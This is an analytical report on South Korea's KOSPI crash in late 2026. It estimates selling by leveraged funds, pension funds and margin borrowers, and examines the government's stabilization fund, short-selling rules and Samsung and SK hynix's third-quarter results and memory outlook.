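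Leveraged funds are also unlikely to buy in a falling market, because daily rebalancing makes them sell after each drop. How much they sold on 15 October depends on their assets that day. They held 9.92 trillion won in late July, and subtracting the 2.3 trillion that individuals withdrew gives an estimate of about 7.6 trillion. This is probably too high, because swings in SK hynix's share price between 29 July and 14 October cost the funds money, even though the price ended close to where it started. The July total may also predate that month's two worst days.

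Some funds had become tiny. Two run by Kiwoom Asset Management held just over 5 billion won each on 20 October, about half of what they held at launch, according to 노 (2026), in *순자산 50억원대로 줄어든 단일종목 레버리지···상폐 기준 '아슬아슬'*. A cautious lower estimate for the whole group is half of 7.6 trillion won. With the money split evenly between the two chipmakers, whose shares fell 10.3% on average, the required sales were:

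high estimate: 2 × 7.6 trillion × 10.3% ≈ 1.6 trillion won

low estimate: 2 × 3.8 trillion × 10.3% ≈ 0.8 trillion won

New money offset a little of the funds' selling. 윤 reports that individuals bought a net 93 billion won of the funds that day, which would have required the funds to add at most 186 billion won of exposure. The funds probably still had to sell, partly through futures, about as much as households bought directly. In June, when the funds were largest, the same fall would have required about 3.6 trillion won of sales, so they put less pressure on the market in October than they could have in the summer.

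These figures exclude funds that track the whole market. After a 7.57% fall in its index, a twofold leveraged fund has to sell about 150 billion won for every trillion won of assets, and a threefold fund has to sell about 450 billion. Lee names one threefold fund, the American-listed Direxion Daily South Korea Bull 3X ETF, among the products that attracted bargain hunters in October.

### The National Pension Service

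Pension funds bought a net 145 billion won on 12 October and 51 billion on 13 October, very little compared with what foreigners sold. From 1 to 16 October overall, pension funds sold a net 213 billion won, only about 1% as much as foreigners did. Jeong Jeom-sig of the People Power Party accused the National Pension Service (NPS) of joining the sell-off, but the data don't separate the NPS from other pension funds.

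The Korea Daily's *KOSPI crash* (2026) attributes the weak support partly to institutions' limits on how much they can hold in shares. For the NPS, the limit itself does not seem to have been the obstacle. Korean shares made up 24.9% of its portfolio at the end of July, according to Lee (2026), in *National Pension Service sees losses mount as Korean stocks plunge*. If it then traded little and its other assets held their value, the share on 15 October can be estimated:

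Korean shares at the end of July: 24.9% × 1,684 trillion ≈ 419 trillion won

after the KOSPI fell from about 6,600 to 5,554: ≈ 353 trillion won

whole fund on 15 October: 1,684 − (419 − 353) ≈ 1,618 trillion won

share in Korean stocks: 353 ÷ 1,618 ≈ 22%

김 (2026) reported a separate estimate in *'반도체 쏠림' 부메랑⋯국민연금, 3분기 보유주식 182조 증발* that fits the first result. The fund's stakes of 5% or more in Korean companies were worth 333.5 trillion won that day, down from 515.9 trillion at the end of June.

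The NPS held 22% of its fund in Korean stocks, far below its ceiling of 28.8%, and could have bought about 110 trillion won more without breaching it. But this share was slightly above its target of 20.8%. The NPS had been reducing its Korean holdings toward that target since 1 July, according to *국민연금 리밸런싱 우려 재점화…삼성전자 팔고 SK하이닉스 샀다* (윤, 2026). Large purchases would have moved it further from the target and added to a portfolio in which Samsung Electronics and SK hynix had caused 72% of the loss since June.

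Lim I-ja, a People Power Party lawmaker, argued that earlier rebalancing would have left the NPS with cash to buy cheap shares. For example, if the fund had held exactly 20.8% of its assets in Korean shares at the June peak, a 39% fall in those shares, with everything else unchanged, would have reduced them to about 14% of the fund. To return to its target, the fund would then have needed to buy around 120 trillion won of Korean shares, almost seven times what foreigners sold in the first half of October.

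To get down to 20.8%, the fund would first have had to sell about 170 trillion won of stock near the top, which would have lowered the peak. The fund's rules might also have let it leave its share at 14%. Even so, Lim is right that a fund that sells during a boom has both the money and a reason to buy after a crash, and in October the NPS had little reason to buy.

### Company buybacks

Samsung Electronics finished its 15 trillion won buyback on 6 October. SK hynix was still buying back its shares, but on 14 October it had 3 trillion won left of its 40 trillion won budget, enough for about three more sessions at its usual pace.

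The trading figures suggest that SK hynix kept buying back its shares during the crash. Investors outside the three main groups, mostly companies, bought a net 0.6 trillion won or so on both 13 and 15 October, and SK hynix probably accounted for much of that. The buyback was still under way on 15 October, but it was clearly about to end, which gave investors a reason to sell before it did.

SK hynix finished buying about a month early, with 23.7 million shares bought, Newsway reported on 21 October. That works out at an average of 1.69 million won per share, a third more than the closing price on 15 October. The company's quick buying in August and September had helped the market recover from the July fall, but it used up most of the money before the shares reached their lowest price.

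### Less short covering to come

In July, short sellers were an unusual source of future demand, because they would eventually have to buy back the shares they had borrowed and sold. The best-known measure is short interest in the iShares MSCI South Korea ETF, the main American-listed fund of Korean shares. The percentage of the fund's units that investors had borrowed and sold reached 27.7% in July and had fallen to 8.7% by mid-October.

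Short sellers of the fund eventually have to buy units in New York to return to their lenders. If their buying lifts the fund's price above the value of the shares it holds, trading firms can profit by buying the shares in Seoul, exchanging them for new units and selling those units. Short covering in the American fund can therefore create demand for Samsung Electronics and SK hynix shares.

Lee reports that investors closed 43% of their short positions within two weeks of the July peak. For every 100 units of the fund, that meant buying back about 12:

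27.7 × 43% ≈ 11.9

In October only 8.7 were left to buy back. Even if every remaining short seller had covered, they would have bought less than in those two weeks of the summer, assuming the fund had stayed about the same size.

Short interest in one American fund measures only some of the bets against Korean shares, because investors can also short individual shares in Seoul. A low figure can be mildly good news, since it means fewer investors are betting on a further fall, but it makes a sudden rebound like August's less likely.

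### Were Korean shares cheap?

Global banks thought the crash had made Korean shares more attractive. Goldman Sachs put the market's forward price-to-earnings ratio at 5.1, which looks extremely low. But Morgan Stanley estimated that shares traded at 1.05 times forward book value (companies' assets minus their debts), which was close to the historical average.

Dividing one by the other explains the difference:

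1.05 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 21%

This figure is the yearly profit analysts expected companies to earn on their net assets. It is approximate because the two banks may not have covered exactly the same companies. Investors were paying an ordinary price for Korean companies' assets, and the shares looked cheap only because analysts expected those assets to earn so much. If profits fell by half, the same share prices would be about ten times earnings. The case for buying therefore depended on whether the memory boom would last, which investors had begun to doubt.

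Morgan Stanley was unsure when a lasting recovery would begin, because of risks abroad and uncertainty about how much money would be available to invest. Jun reports that Hyundai Motor Securities thought foreign investors might gradually return around the late-October earnings announcements and the American midterm elections in early November. A fund manager whose clients could withdraw money at any time could reasonably wait a few weeks for that news, even if the shares were cheap.

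A recovery did not necessarily need huge purchases, because prices depend on how eager sellers are as well as on how much money buyers have. On Monday 19 October the KOSPI opened 3.17% lower and closed 1.76% higher, while institutions bought a net 575 billion won, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea’s KOSPI Erases 3.17% Opening Drop to Close 1.76% Higher* (2026). That was about a third of what they had bought on 15 October, when the index crashed.

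The VKOSPI reading of 56 on 15 October was little help in judging when the selling would end. The pattern Chung doubted, that the KOSPI usually rebounds after the VKOSPI passes 45, rests on only three crises and had already failed once in 2026. Three months after the VKOSPI's record on 29 June, the KOSPI was about 18% below its level at the start of July. The VKOSPI was still just above 45 on 31 August, so the pattern also pointed to a rebound then, five weeks before the October slide began.

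## Household losses and the government's response

South Korea has 14.42 million retail investors (Lee, 2026, *Taiwan, China tap market rescue funds. Why won't Korea?*), more than a quarter of its population. Kim Jin-wook, chief Korea economist at Citi, estimated that households could lose 563 trillion won on shares from July to December 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans*). That is about 39 million won ($29,000) per investor.

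Kim calculated the losses from the returns of the KOSPI and the American Nasdaq index, not from investors' accounts. The estimate starts at the end of June, close to the peak. Much of the loss was therefore unrealised profit from earlier in the year. On 23 November, the KOSPI was still about 12% higher than at the end of 2025, but 48% below its record close.

Many investors fell between those two cases. In *하루에 수천만원씩 날아갔다”…코스피 8% 폭락에 개미들 '패닉'*, a self-employed man in his forties told 이 (2026) that he had been more than 300 million won ahead at one point in 2026 but was making a loss by 15 October. He had wanted to sell two months earlier, but most analysts' reports he read recommended buying.

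### Margin loans and forced sales

Households that had borrowed lost a larger part of their savings. Margin loans exceeded 38 trillion won in late June (김 and 최, 2026, *숨고르는 개미, 실탄은 더 쌓였다…예탁금 132조·신용융자 38조 돌파*). By 27 November, they had dropped below 25 trillion won for the first time in 11 months, according to Korea Financial Investment Association data (이, 2026, *코스피 출렁이자 '빚투' 급감…신용잔고 11개월만에 25조 아래로*).

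Between June and November, the loans shrank by about a third while the KOSPI lost almost half its value, so borrowers' debt rose relative to the value of the market.

Newsway reported that more than 2 trillion won of the reduction came in the week of the October crash. In the same five days, brokers sold more than 300 billion won of shares that buyers had not paid for on time. Foreign investors sold over 10 trillion won net on three of those days, so these forced sales were a small part of the selling. The 300 billion won doesn't include sales against margin loans, which may account for some of the 2 trillion won.

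Forced sales rose again in November. Unpaid purchases increased from 906.6 billion won on 6 November to 1.105 trillion on 9 November, and brokers forcibly sold 37.9 billion won of shares in one day, according to 이데일리's *빚내서 주식했다가 망했다"…하루 만에 '379억' 강제처분* (2026). The one-day total was less than a quarter of the forced sales on 5 June, when more people were buying on credit.

### Spending, bank lending and the won

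Kim estimated that the losses would reduce household spending by 8.4 trillion won, about as much as an interest-rate increase of 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points would:

8.4 ÷ 563 ≈ 1.5%

Kim forecast that households would cut their spending by 1.5 won for every 100 won they lost. The total cut would be less than 1% of what Korean households spend in a year. People who had borrowed would probably cut more, because they lost more of their savings and still had to repay their loans.

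The wider economy was growing quickly. On 23 November, Finance Minister Lee Hyoung-il still expected growth in the high 3% range for 2026, according to *Korea ready to deploy market stabilization fund if conditions warrant* (Jun, 2026).

Banks' loans to households grew by 5 trillion won in October and passed 1,200 trillion for the first time, Newsway reported. Mortgages accounted for 3.3 trillion won of the increase. Other household loans, which had fallen in September, rose by 1.7 trillion. Some people may have used that money to buy shares after the crash or to repay their brokers, but the lending figures don't show what borrowers did with it.

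The won strengthened slightly, from 1,338.3 to the dollar on the day before the October crash to 1,326.1 at the close on 1 December. Strong exports are the most likely reason. They reached a record $121.6 billion in November, double the total a year earlier, and chips made up 51.8% of them, according to Lee's *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (2026).

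chip exports in November: $121.6 billion × 51.8% ≈ $63 billion

foreign net selling of shares from September to late November: 55 trillion won ÷ 1,326 ≈ $41 billion

One month of chip exports therefore earned more dollars than foreign investors could have bought with the proceeds of almost three months of share sales. The comparison is rough, because exporters don't convert all their dollars into won and South Korea also needs dollars for imports. But it helps explain why the won was much weaker in early June. Foreigners sold 49 trillion won of shares in June alone, and monthly chip exports, which exceeded $50 billion from September onward, were still below that level.

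### Relief for margin borrowers

The authorities met on 15 October and called the fall excessive, but they did not buy shares. Four days later President Lee Jae Myung told reporters that direct government intervention in the stock market was "undesirable" and could cause serious problems.

The government's first concrete measure came on 6 November, after the KOSPI had lost 11% in two days. When brokers make a margin loan, they must hold collateral worth at least 140% of it. They must then keep the collateral at or above a minimum they set themselves, usually also about 140%. The Financial Supervisory Service suspended this second requirement from 9 November to 31 January 2027 (윤, 2026, *증시 폭락 '반대매매' 완화, 신용융자 담보비율 의무 3개월 면제*; 문, 2026, *이틀 새 11% 빠진 코스피에 ···금감원, 담보비율 유지 의무 한시 면제*). It did so with a no-action letter, which is a promise not to penalize firms for breaking a rule.

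The letter allowed brokers to be more lenient but did not require it. KB Securities lowered its minimum from 140% to 130% for all customers, and NH Investment & Securities did the same for customers who agreed. Korea Investment & Securities let some borrowers delay a forced sale by one business day, according to *반대매매 담보의무 면제 3개월의 역설⋯'빚투' 이자 부담 눈덩이* (윤, 2026).

The earlier example of a margin loan, with 45 of savings and 55 of debt, gives an idea of how much this helped. Suppose the investor bought 100 of shares on 8 October and they moved exactly with the KOSPI:

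| Date | Value of the shares | Collateral as a percentage of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | 100 | 182% |
| 6 November | 76.4 | 139% |
| 23 November | 71.1 | 129% |
| 1 December | 79.8 | 145% |

Under the old minimum, this investor would have had to add money or face a forced sale after 6 November. The 130% minimum postponed that by about two weeks. With a slightly smaller loan, the investor would have stayed above the new minimum until the rebound at the end of the month. But the change came too late for people who had borrowed as heavily near the June peak, because they had fallen below both minimums long before November.

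Borrowers also continued to pay interest, at rates that rose with the length of the loan. Major brokers charged 4–6% a year for the first week and mostly around 9% for loans of 61 to 90 days. Interest on a loan of 100 million won came to about 90,000 to 120,000 won for a week and 1.8 to 2.34 million won for 90 days.

Brokers took on more risk in return for that interest. Collateral worth 140% of a loan can lose 28.6% of its value and still cover the loan, but collateral worth 130% can lose only 23.1%. In November the KOSPI sometimes fell by 5–6% in a day. Newsway reported another criticism, that forced sales could bunch together after 31 January if prices had not recovered.

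The measure could slow selling by households but not by foreigners. Even if every margin borrower had been about to sell, their loans of roughly 25 trillion won were less than half of what foreigners had sold since September.

### From the 13 November meeting to the stabilization fund

Retail investors wanted the government to buy shares. South Korea has a stock market stabilization fund, through which financial institutions pool money to buy shares in a crisis. Taiwan and China had used rescue funds in early November, and Taiwan had used its own ten times since 2000. Anna Wu, founder of the Australian firm Floodlines Research, called the Korean fund a "last bullet". Wu thought the authorities were unlikely to use it soon, but said they might if the KOSPI fell below 5,000.

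On 13 November President Lee chaired a meeting on capital market policy. Kim of Citi said at the meeting that foreign investors thought the government would discourage short sellers just by signalling that it might use the fund (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI rout fuels calls for bolder stabilization measures*).

The government gave that signal nine days later, on Sunday 22 November, when the finance minister and the heads of the central bank and the two financial regulators agreed to prepare the fund. The KOSPI had closed at 4,869.96 two days earlier.

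South Korea had set up such funds five times but used them only in 1990, 2003 and 2008. The existing fund dates from the COVID-19 crash of 2020. Institutions pledged 10.76 trillion won and paid in about 1 trillion, but the market recovered before the fund bought anything. Choi (2026) explained in *Can 2008-era tool stop the latest market rout?* that the fund works through capital calls, in which banks, insurers, brokers and others promise money in advance and pay it in when called on.

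The fund's investment committee approved a request for money on 29 November, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s stock market stabilization fund exposes risks of chip-led growth* (2026). 류's *금융당국, 10조7600억원 증안펀드 자금 납입 즉각 개시…규모 추가 확대 추진* (2026) reported that financial firms and the FSC agreed the next day to start payments at once and to enlarge the fund. On 2 December contributors paid in 1.076 trillion won, a tenth of their pledges.

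By 4 December, the fund had not bought any shares and its expansion was not settled. Press reports mentioned 20 trillion won, roughly double the existing pledges.

| | Trillion won | Compared with foreign net selling since September | Sessions of foreign selling at the pace of early October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in on 2 December | 1.076 | 2% | 0.6 |
| Existing pledges | 10.76 | 20% | 6 |
| Reported size after expansion | 20 | 36% | 11 |

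The pledges had also become much smaller relative to the market. The broker Hanwha Investment & Securities calculated that they equaled 0.92% of the value of all Korean shares in March 2020 but only 0.25% on 20 November 2026, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's $8.1 bil. market stabilization fund may fall short of stemming rout*. To match its 2020 weight, the fund would need almost 40 trillion won:

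10.76 × 0.92 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 39.6

Manishi Raychaudhuri, who runs the Hong Kong firm Emmer Capital Partners, thought foreign selling would overwhelm any stabilization fund smaller than 25–30 trillion won. David Chung of Redpoint Partners added up all the large domestic purchases that seemed possible, from the fund, the National Pension Service and SK hynix's new buyback, and got 31–35 trillion won. None of these purchases was guaranteed, and their total was well below the 55 trillion won that foreigners had sold.

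But a fund doesn't have to buy everything that foreigners sell. Koh Yeon-soo, an analyst at Hana Securities, expected an additional buyer to help break the cycle in which falling prices force investors to sell, which pushes prices down further. Breaking that cycle takes much less money than reversing the whole decline, especially if other investors keep their shares because they expect the fund to buy.

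Past stabilization funds offer only weak support for either side. *Financial firms seek softer rules as stock stabilization fund may grow* (Jun, 2026) cites a Korea Capital Market Institute report that the 4.86 trillion won fund of 1990 failed to stop the market's fall. Prices rose after purchases in 2003 and 2008, but economic conditions were also improving. In 2008 the fund spent only about 515 billion won over roughly four months, yet the KOSPI rose 5.8% on the first day of buying, which suggests that the announcement affected prices more than the purchases did.

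In 2026 the signal had a mixed effect. The KOSPI fell 3.31% the day after the 22 November meeting and another 6.16% on 25 November. It then jumped 6.21% on 30 November, when institutions began to contribute. On 1 December foreigners bought a net 928 billion won of shares, before the fund had spent anything. Expectations of an expanded fund may have encouraged them, as may the record exports reported that morning.

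Wu doubted that the fund could change the trend, because Korean memory shares were falling along with chip shares everywhere. That is probably right about the long run, since the fund could ease a panic but not increase AI companies' orders for memory.

The fund would buy mostly index products, such as ETFs that track the KOSPI 200 and the Kosdaq 150. This spares officials from choosing companies, but roughly half of the money spent on KOSPI 200 products would go into Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. Newsway reported that Samsung Asset Management runs the main fund and that other managers under it make the purchases.

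Banks had their own reasons to hesitate to pledge more. Bank rules treat 40% of an unpaid pledge as cash that the bank may have to hand over within 30 days. A bank that pledges another 1 trillion won must add 400 billion won to its possible outflows when it calculates how much cash and other liquid assets it needs. The pledge also lowers its capital ratio, a measure of its ability to absorb losses.

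In 2020 regulators relaxed both kinds of rule. They cut the risk weight on banks' investments in the fund from 300% to 100%, and temporarily lowered the share of expected outflows that liquid assets had to cover from 100% to 85%. In early December 2026 regulators were still deciding how much relief they could offer within international standards.

### Larger buyback orders

The 22 November package also let companies buy back their own shares more quickly by allowing larger daily orders for three months from 24 November. A daily limit normally prevents companies from using large orders to manipulate the price. Under this limit, according to The Korea Daily's *Securities Stabilization Fund* (2026), a company may order up to the larger of 10% of the shares it plans to buy and 25% of its average daily trading volume over the past month, but never more than 1% of all its shares.

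The limit does not seem to have constrained SK hynix, the biggest buyer. The 10% rule allowed it to buy about 4 trillion won of shares a day under its 40 trillion won program, but it spent only about 1 trillion. The change could help companies with smaller programs buy heavily on days when share prices fall sharply, but it does not give them more money. SK hynix's new program was smaller than its first and spread over a longer period.

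The authorities also promised to give borrowers better warning of forced sales, according to the news site iNews24, and set up a task force on capital market reform, Newsway reported, but neither measure brought new buyers into the market.

### The dispute over short selling

The last part of the package was a three-month campaign by the Financial Supervisory Service and the Korea Exchange against illegal short selling. Many retail investors wanted all short selling banned. A petition to ban it on the Kosdaq drew more than 10,000 signatures, and the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported on 26 November that some in the securities industry also saw a growing need for a ban.

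Investors sold 21.6 trillion won of shares short on the two boards in the 14 sessions from 2 to 19 November. Foreigners made 16.21 trillion won of these sales, or 75.1%. Short sales averaged about 1.5 trillion won a day, a few percent of all trading, which often exceeded 40 trillion won a day according to Raychaudhuri.

These gross figures count each short sale but not the purchase that later closes it, so they can't be compared directly with foreigners' net selling of 55 trillion won. An investor who shorts 100 shares in the morning and buys them back in the afternoon adds 100 to short sales and nothing to net selling.

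Short sellers also targeted the two chipmakers less than their size would suggest. On 20 November, when the KOSPI fell 5.21%, short sales totaled 1.41 trillion won. SK hynix accounted for 160 billion won and Samsung Electronics for 134 billion, together about 21% of the total, although the two companies made up nearly half of the KOSPI's value.

Short selling can deepen a fall when buyers are scarce, so the petitioners had a reasonable argument about the short term. Yun Jung-in, who heads Fibonacci Asset Management Global in Singapore, agreed that a ban might ease selling pressure. But Yun thought a ban unlikely, because foreign funds and institutions also sell short to protect themselves against losses on shares they own. Without that protection, some will sell the shares instead or stay out of the market. A ban on new short positions would also remove some later demand, because short sellers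 eventually have to buy shares back.

The government's main concern was MSCI, the American company whose indexes many global funds follow. MSCI classes South Korea as an emerging market, and successive governments have sought developed status, which would open the market to more long-term foreign money. In June 2026 MSCI again left the country off its list of candidates for promotion, partly because Korean rules for monitoring short sales were a burden on investors. South Korea had banned short selling entirely from November 2023 to March 2025, so another ban would have strengthened the impression that it changes its rules whenever prices fall.

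Taiwan took a middle course, barring investors from selling short below the previous day's closing price from 23 November. If a share closed at 100 and trades at 97 the next day, a short seller has to ask for at least 100 and wait for the price to recover. The Korea Times reported that the rule covered only shares that had fallen the day before, but The Korea Daily reported that it applied regardless of the previous day's change, with exceptions for hedging by securities and futures firms. Taiwan also raised the minimum margin ratio for short sales from 130% to 150%.

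Finance minister Lee Hyoung-il said South Korea already had similar rules, and that they were stricter than those of other advanced economies. But Korea's uptick rule generally compares a short seller's order with the last trade, not with the previous close. In the same example, an investor in Seoul could sell short at 97 if the last trade was at 97. Taiwan's rule is therefore much stricter on days when prices open sharply lower, as they did in Seoul on 15 October.

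Taiwan's losses were already smaller than South Korea's before its new rule took effect, so they are not evidence that the rule worked. By 20 November the TAIEX was down 27.7% from its peak and the KOSPI was down 46.6%. A similar rule in South Korea would probably have hurt the MSCI bid less than a short-selling ban, since short sellers could still have traded when prices rose. In late November, however, the South Korean government chose to enforce its existing rules more strictly.

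## From the October crash to 4 December 2026

The rebound after the crash lasted two sessions. On 20 October the KOSPI fell 3.73% to 5,552.74, just below its close on the day of the crash, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks slide nearly 4% on AI jitters, unrest in France* (2026). The index lost another 15% over the next five weeks, although the two chipmakers reported record profits during that time.

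| 2026 | KOSPI close | Change on the day | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | 5,552.74 | −3.73% | doubts about AI credit |
| 28 October | | more than +6% | SK hynix's results |
| 6 November | about 5,060 | about −6% | fears of a peak in AI investment |
| 20 November | 4,869.96 | −5.21% | fall in technology shares across Asia |
| 23 November | about 4,709 | −3.31% | lowest level during trading, 4,586.80 |
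| 24 November | about 5,006 | +6.32% | Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia |
| 25 November | 4,697.51 | −6.16% | price target cuts, tariff fears |
| 30 November | about 5,221 | +6.21% | payments to the stabilization fund |
| 3 December | 5,518.27 | +3.17% | sixth daily rise in a row |
| 4 December | 5,241.55 | −5.01% | report on OpenAI's revenue |

### Record profits in the third quarter

SK hynix published its results on 28 October and Samsung Electronics on 29 October. Together they made an operating profit of about 191 trillion won in the third quarter, up from 150 trillion in the second.

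| Third quarter of 2026, trillion won | Samsung Electronics | of which chip division | SK hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 195.3 | 147.1 | 104.6 |
| Operating profit | 107.4 | 106.5 | 83.3 |
| Margin | 55% | 72% | 80% |
| Operating profit compared with Q2 | +20% | +19% | +38% |

Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK hynix's profit was 8% above the 76.96 trillion won analysts had expected. Its shares rose 10.89% that day. Samsung's total matched the estimate it had published before the crash, so only the breakdown was new. The division that makes phones, televisions and appliances lost 0.8 trillion won, less than analysts had feared, according to 박 (2026) in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*.

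One worry in October was that memory prices were rising more slowly. SK hynix's NAND price growth did slow, but its DRAM prices rose almost as fast as before. The company said on its earnings call that its average DRAM price had risen by a percentage in the high 20s, compared with 30% in the second quarter. Part of the increase came from HBM4, which sells for more than the previous generation. The average NAND price rose by a percentage in the mid-20s, about half the second quarter's increase.

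Samsung's quarterly report shows how much of the boom came from prices. Its average memory price from January to September was about 270% above the 2025 average, or 3.7 times as high, as 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*, reported. Dividing the growth in revenue by the growth in price gives a rough figure for volume:

monthly memory revenue in 2025: 104.1 trillion ÷ 12 ≈ 8.7 trillion won

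monthly memory revenue, January to September 2026: 336.3 trillion ÷ 9 ≈ 37.4 trillion won

growth in volume: (37.4 ÷ 8.7) ÷ 3.7 ≈ 1.16

Samsung sold about 16% more memory a month than in 2025, and its monthly memory revenue was more than four times as high. Its memory production lines were running at full capacity, so it could not have sold much more.

Net profit was weaker at both companies. Samsung's was about 75 trillion won, below the 89 trillion analysts had forecast, according to *三星电子Q3营收再创新高，季度营业利润首次破百万亿韩元，但净利仍低于预期* (鲍, 2026). SK hynix's fell 58% from the second quarter, to 39.8 trillion won, because the company lost 22.9 trillion won on the value of its investments and 11.6 trillion on exchange rates. These losses were unrelated to chip sales volumes or prices, and largely reversed the kind of gains that had made its second-quarter net profit larger than its revenue.

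The results disproved the idea that profits had already peaked, but they covered a period that ended a week before the October slide began. Investors had mostly been worried about 2027 and 2028.

### What the chipmakers said about 2027

Both companies told investors that memory would remain scarce. Samsung expected record spending on AI infrastructure in 2027 and a wider gap between AI-related memory demand and supply than in 2026 (Baburajan, 2026, *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*). Samsung gave no forecast for its own chip revenue.

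SK hynix had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, up from about ten in July, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Counting orders still under negotiation, it said on its conference call that it had in effect sold all the DRAM and HBM it could make until the end of 2029 (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*). Up to half of that output was therefore still under discussion, although SK hynix thought these customers very likely to buy.

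The company also said that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Such requests are a poor measure of how much customers need, because a buyer that expects to receive only half of what it orders has a reason to order double.

Analysts asked about reports that a large customer, rumored to be Nvidia, would use HBM stacks of eight chips instead of twelve. SK hynix said customers wanted to spread a limited supply over more processors, and that each chip in the next generation would hold more data, making up for much of the lost capacity. This explanation is plausible, but it also means customers can manage with less memory per processor when they have to.

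SK hynix had already agreed volumes and prices for its 2027 HBM sales. It expected HBM4's higher price to narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, which had become more profitable than HBM earlier in the year. It disclosed more about prices in its other long-term contracts than in the summer. These prices follow the market within a range that SK hynix agrees with each customer, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*.

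A price range includes a minimum. Suppose a maker has revenue of 100 and fixed costs of 20, and the market price falls 40%. If half of its output is under contracts whose price cannot fall by more than 20%, then:

profit without contracts: 60 − 20 = 40

profit with contracts: (50 × 0.8) + (50 × 0.6) − 20 = 50

With the contracts, the maker's profit falls from 80 to 50 instead of to 40, which is still a drop of more than a third. A minimum price 40% or more below today's would not help at all. SK hynix said the ranges differ between customers and products, so outsiders can't tell how much the contracts protect it.

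In *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, Hsiao (2026) wrote that memory's boom-and-bust pattern was giving way "for now" to something more predictable. The contracts support this view for quantities, but their prices had not yet been through a downturn.

Both companies were also investing much more. Samsung planned capital expenditure of 84.4 trillion won in 2026, up 60% from 52.7 trillion in 2025. Chips accounted for 76.8 trillion of the 2026 plan. Samsung had spent 56.9 trillion by the end of September, leaving 27.5 trillion for the fourth quarter, compared with an average of 19 trillion a quarter until then.

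SK hynix said its capital expenditure would rise substantially again in 2027, partly to equip its first factory at Yongin. To limit the risk of a surplus, it planned to construct the buildings early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand required. It had also dropped the idea of listing Solidigm, its American maker of solid-state drives, on the stock market because chip shares had fallen. The listing would have paid for part of Solidigm's expansion.

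### The November falls

Optimism after SK hynix's results lasted about a week. On Friday 6 November, fears that AI investment was close to its peak led to panic selling of chip shares. The KOSPI opened 2.24% lower at 5,263.26 and then fell by more than 8%, dropping below 5,000 for the first time since January. It closed at about 5,060, down 11% in two days.

Park (2026), in *AI investment fears spark panic selling in Samsung, SK hynix*, reported that a circuit breaker halted trading for 20 minutes, three minutes after the market opened, and that the index then fell more than 8%. This order of events cannot be right, because the exchange's rules require the 8% fall to come before the halt. The halt was still very probably a circuit breaker, because the index did fall below that day's threshold of about 4,953 and a sidecar cannot take effect in the first five minutes of the session. The exact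 time of the halt is less certain.

Two weeks later, on 20 November, the KOSPI fell 5.21% to close at 4,869.96. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had just completed a record stock market listing, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned that the company might issue bonds. *Seoul stocks dip to 10-month low* (Lee, 2026) reported that investors took this as a reminder of how much money Anthropic still needed, even after the listing. An American short seller, Hunterbrook Capital, also alleged that AMD's software had reached a Chinese server maker under US sanctions.

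On 20 November, Taiwan's TAIEX fell 6.23% and Japan's Nikkei 4.74%. On 15 October the TAIEX had fallen less than half as much as the KOSPI, which suggested that fears about memory chips caused much of the Korean loss. The November fall looks more like a broad sell-off of AI hardware stocks.

Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities thought investors had become less willing to buy because prices kept falling after good news, including Nvidia's better-than-expected earnings. This may also explain why the chipmakers' record profits had little lasting effect on prices.

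On Monday 23 November the index fell as low as 4,586.80, 51% below its June high. Choi cites industry estimates that the two chipmakers account for nearly 70% of the market value lost since the peak. By then foreign investors had sold a net 220 trillion won of shares that year.

The KOSPI rose 6.32% the next day, after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Turmoil over the leadership of Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, had added to November's losses.

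The gain lasted one day. On 25 November the KOSPI fell 6.16% to 4,697.51, its lowest close of the whole decline. Samsung Electronics lost 9.87% and SK hynix 11.05%, almost exactly as much as on 15 October, but the rest of the market held up much better. With the October weights, the two companies account for about 4.8 of the 6.16 percentage points:

(0.26 × 9.87) + (0.20 × 11.05) ≈ 4.8

(6.16 − 4.8) ÷ 0.54 ≈ 2.5%

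The other companies therefore fell by an average of about 2.5%, half as much as on 15 October. The Kosdaq lost 2.29%.

Park (2026), in *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh*, linked the fall to banks' lower price targets for the two chipmakers and to speculation that the United States would impose tariffs on countries that subsidize their industries. The lower targets can't fully explain the timing, because Goldman Sachs had published its report on Sunday and chip shares had surged on Tuesday. But the banks' reports raised doubts about memory itself, and Huang's return didn't address them.

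### Will memory still be scarce in 2028?

Morgan Stanley cut its price targets on 9 November and Goldman Sachs on 22 November. The new targets were still far above the market price.

| Target price, won | Before | After | Cut | New target compared with the close on 25 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, SK hynix | 3,500,000 | 2,000,000 | 43% | +94% |
| Goldman Sachs, Samsung Electronics | 500,000 | 350,000 | 30% | +105% |
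| Morgan Stanley, SK hynix | 2,600,000 | 1,600,000 | 38% | +55% |
| Morgan Stanley, Samsung Electronics | 381,000 | 309,000 | 19% | +81% |

Both banks expected the risk of a downturn to begin in 2028, when new factories would be producing. Morgan Stanley analyst Shawn Kim called the market's fear a "2028 profit cliff". Goldman Sachs expected CXMT's growing output and weaker demand for memory in PCs and phones to ease the shortage.

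| | 2027 | 2028 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | DRAM supply 5.1% short of demand | DRAM 1.2% short in 2028; DRAM and NAND prices each down about 20% |
| Morgan Stanley | | risk of a sharp fall in profits from 2028 |
| Samsung Electronics | wider shortage than in 2026 | shortage until 2028 |
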